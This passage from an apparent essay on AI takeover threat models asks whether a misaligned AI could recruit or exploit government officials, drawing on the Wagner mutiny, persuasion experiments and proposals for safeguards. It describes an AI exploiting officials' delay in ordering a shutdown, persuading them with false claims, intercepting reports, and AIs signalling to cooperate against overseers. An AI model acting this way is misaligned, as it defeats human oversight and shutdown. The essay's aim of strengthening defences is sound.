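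Governments can also use AI to watch for plots, and AI systems could read far more of what officers say than the DGCIM's small interception team. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to make surveillance and selective prosecution much easier, and regards this mainly as a danger, because a leader could use it against lawful opponents. Such surveillance would make plotting harder for humans. Whether it would hinder a misaligned AI depends on whether the monitoring system was trustworthy, since a system that shared the misaligned AI's aims could ignore the evidence or tell that AI who had reported it.

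Other AI systems might inform on the AI too. Redwood Research suggests that an early misaligned AI, too weak to take over by itself, might accept payment for revealing security flaws or the signals AI systems could use to tell each other to cooperate against their overseers. Sceptics reply that much more capable systems would probably find other ways to communicate, and that humans are unlikely to make them a credible offer of a large share of future resources. That may be true of very powerful systems, but while an AI still needs officials, other systems of about the same strength may have good reason to inform on it.

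### When officials only have to wait

Russian officials did not help Prigozhin, but much of his route was open because few people tried to block it. An AI could benefit from the same passivity if it already had the access it needed and only had to keep it. It would not need an official to change sides, only to put off ordering a shutdown while he waited for more information or for someone senior to decide.

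Waiting would probably be easy to justify. The early signs of an AI takeover might look like a software fault, a foreign hacking attack or a false alarm. Shutting down a widely used system would disrupt hospitals, businesses and perhaps the armed forces, and everyone would know who had ordered it. Suppose an official would lose 20 units by shutting the system down needlessly and 50 by failing to act in a real emergency, because others would share the blame for inaction. He would act only if he thought the chance of a real emergency was at least 29 per cent. If a rule protected officials who acted in good faith, and he would lose only 5 for a needless shutdown, that threshold would fall to 9 per cent.

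Delay may also do more harm than it did in 2023. Prigozhin's vehicles could travel only as fast as the road allowed. Forethought thinks that advanced AI systems could do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Even if that estimate is far too high, an AI could do a great deal before officials had met to decide on a response.

The need for officials to act is the obstacle in the two crises that a well-placed AI could most easily avoid.

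### How well AI systems persuade people

Experiments show that AI systems can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

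The human persuaders included random online workers, the best 87 of 1,154 contestants in a persuasion tournament, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The debaters, who could choose the issues and were paid to research them, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. The canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI systems. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

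The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had been coached against it disappeared. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. An official told by an AI that his colleagues had changed sides might therefore be unable to judge from the conversation alone whether the claim was true.

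In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. These donations are better evidence of persuasion than a reported change of opinion, because the participants gave up money.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

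Studies found that chatbots swayed voters less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. About one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles changed how they said they would vote. David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

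How much of this happens outside experiments is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had technology this persuasive, its effects should be visible, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon also thinks the ability may be harder to turn into real influence than the experiments suggest. Their caution is reasonable, although secretly influencing one official would not show up in an election result or an opinion poll.

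### Why treason is harder than a donation

An official who helped an AI would risk prison and might need several colleagues to take the same risk, whereas a participant who gave away a pound risked only that pound, and her decision did not depend on what anyone else did. The participant also decided right after the conversation. An official might have weeks to reconsider, and the follow-up suggests that much of the effect could fade before he acted. However, an AI could talk to him again, and officials may talk to AI systems every day. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

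People also often agree with a cause without acting on it. Many Russian officials thought Prigozhin was right about the army but did not help him. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that an AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So the method that changed opinions most may not be the best way to get people to act.

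Suppose, generously, that an AI could raise an official's estimate of its chance of winning by 13 points, about as much as the AI systems moved opinions on policy. An official who began at 50 per cent would rise to 63, still below the 77 per cent he needs in the payoff model's first example. One who began at 65 per cent would reach 78 and join. On these assumptions, persuasion would win over only officials who were already close to joining, and most officials in a stable government would start much lower than 65 per cent.

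The experiments are more relevant to small favours. An official who grants access a day early, or waits an hour before raising an alarm, may think he is risking no more than a mild reprimand, which is closer to giving away a pound than to joining a coup. But people do refuse such requests. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, the person responsible for maintaining a program refused to give in to pressure from an AI agent.

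### Helping officials to refuse

Early, clear orders would help most with passivity. Russian troops in 2023 were probably passive largely because they lacked such orders. Officials who run or rely on powerful AI systems should know before a crisis who may order a shutdown, and what to do if they cannot reach that person. They also need a way to confirm orders without using the AI system in question. Otherwise, they may believe false messages or reject genuine ones, as bloggers did when they took Prigozhin's voice for a deepfake.

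An official who is approached needs someone safe to tell. If reports go through an AI system, a misaligned AI might intercept them, so officials should have at least one way to report directly to a person. They should also be able to report late. Someone who listened for a month, or did a small favour before he understood what he was dealing with, will keep quiet if he expects to be punished like a conspirator. The Russian Defence Ministry made a similar offer during the Wagner march, when it promised safety to fighters who got in touch.

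But leniency needs a limit. If officials could help an AI and still be forgiven for reporting it once it began to lose, they would have as little reason to hurry as officers had under Guaidó's amnesty bill. A better policy would protect people who come forward before they have caused serious harm, and protect them less the longer they have knowingly helped.

Officials who refuse to help a misaligned AI need protection from their own side. If an official can lose his clearance or post just because an AI approached him, others will hide that they were approached. Suspicion can even drive a loyal official to defect, as it may have done with Cristopher Figuera.

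Governments can also limit what winning over one official achieves. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that orders to these systems should pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one. It also recommends training AI systems to follow the law, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and logging how people use them. A determined leader could remove some of these measures, but Forethought thinks they would still help, partly because many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

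These protections should not depend entirely on the head of government. An official may have to refuse an illegal order from a president who controls the AI systems, and will need a way to report it to someone the president does not control.
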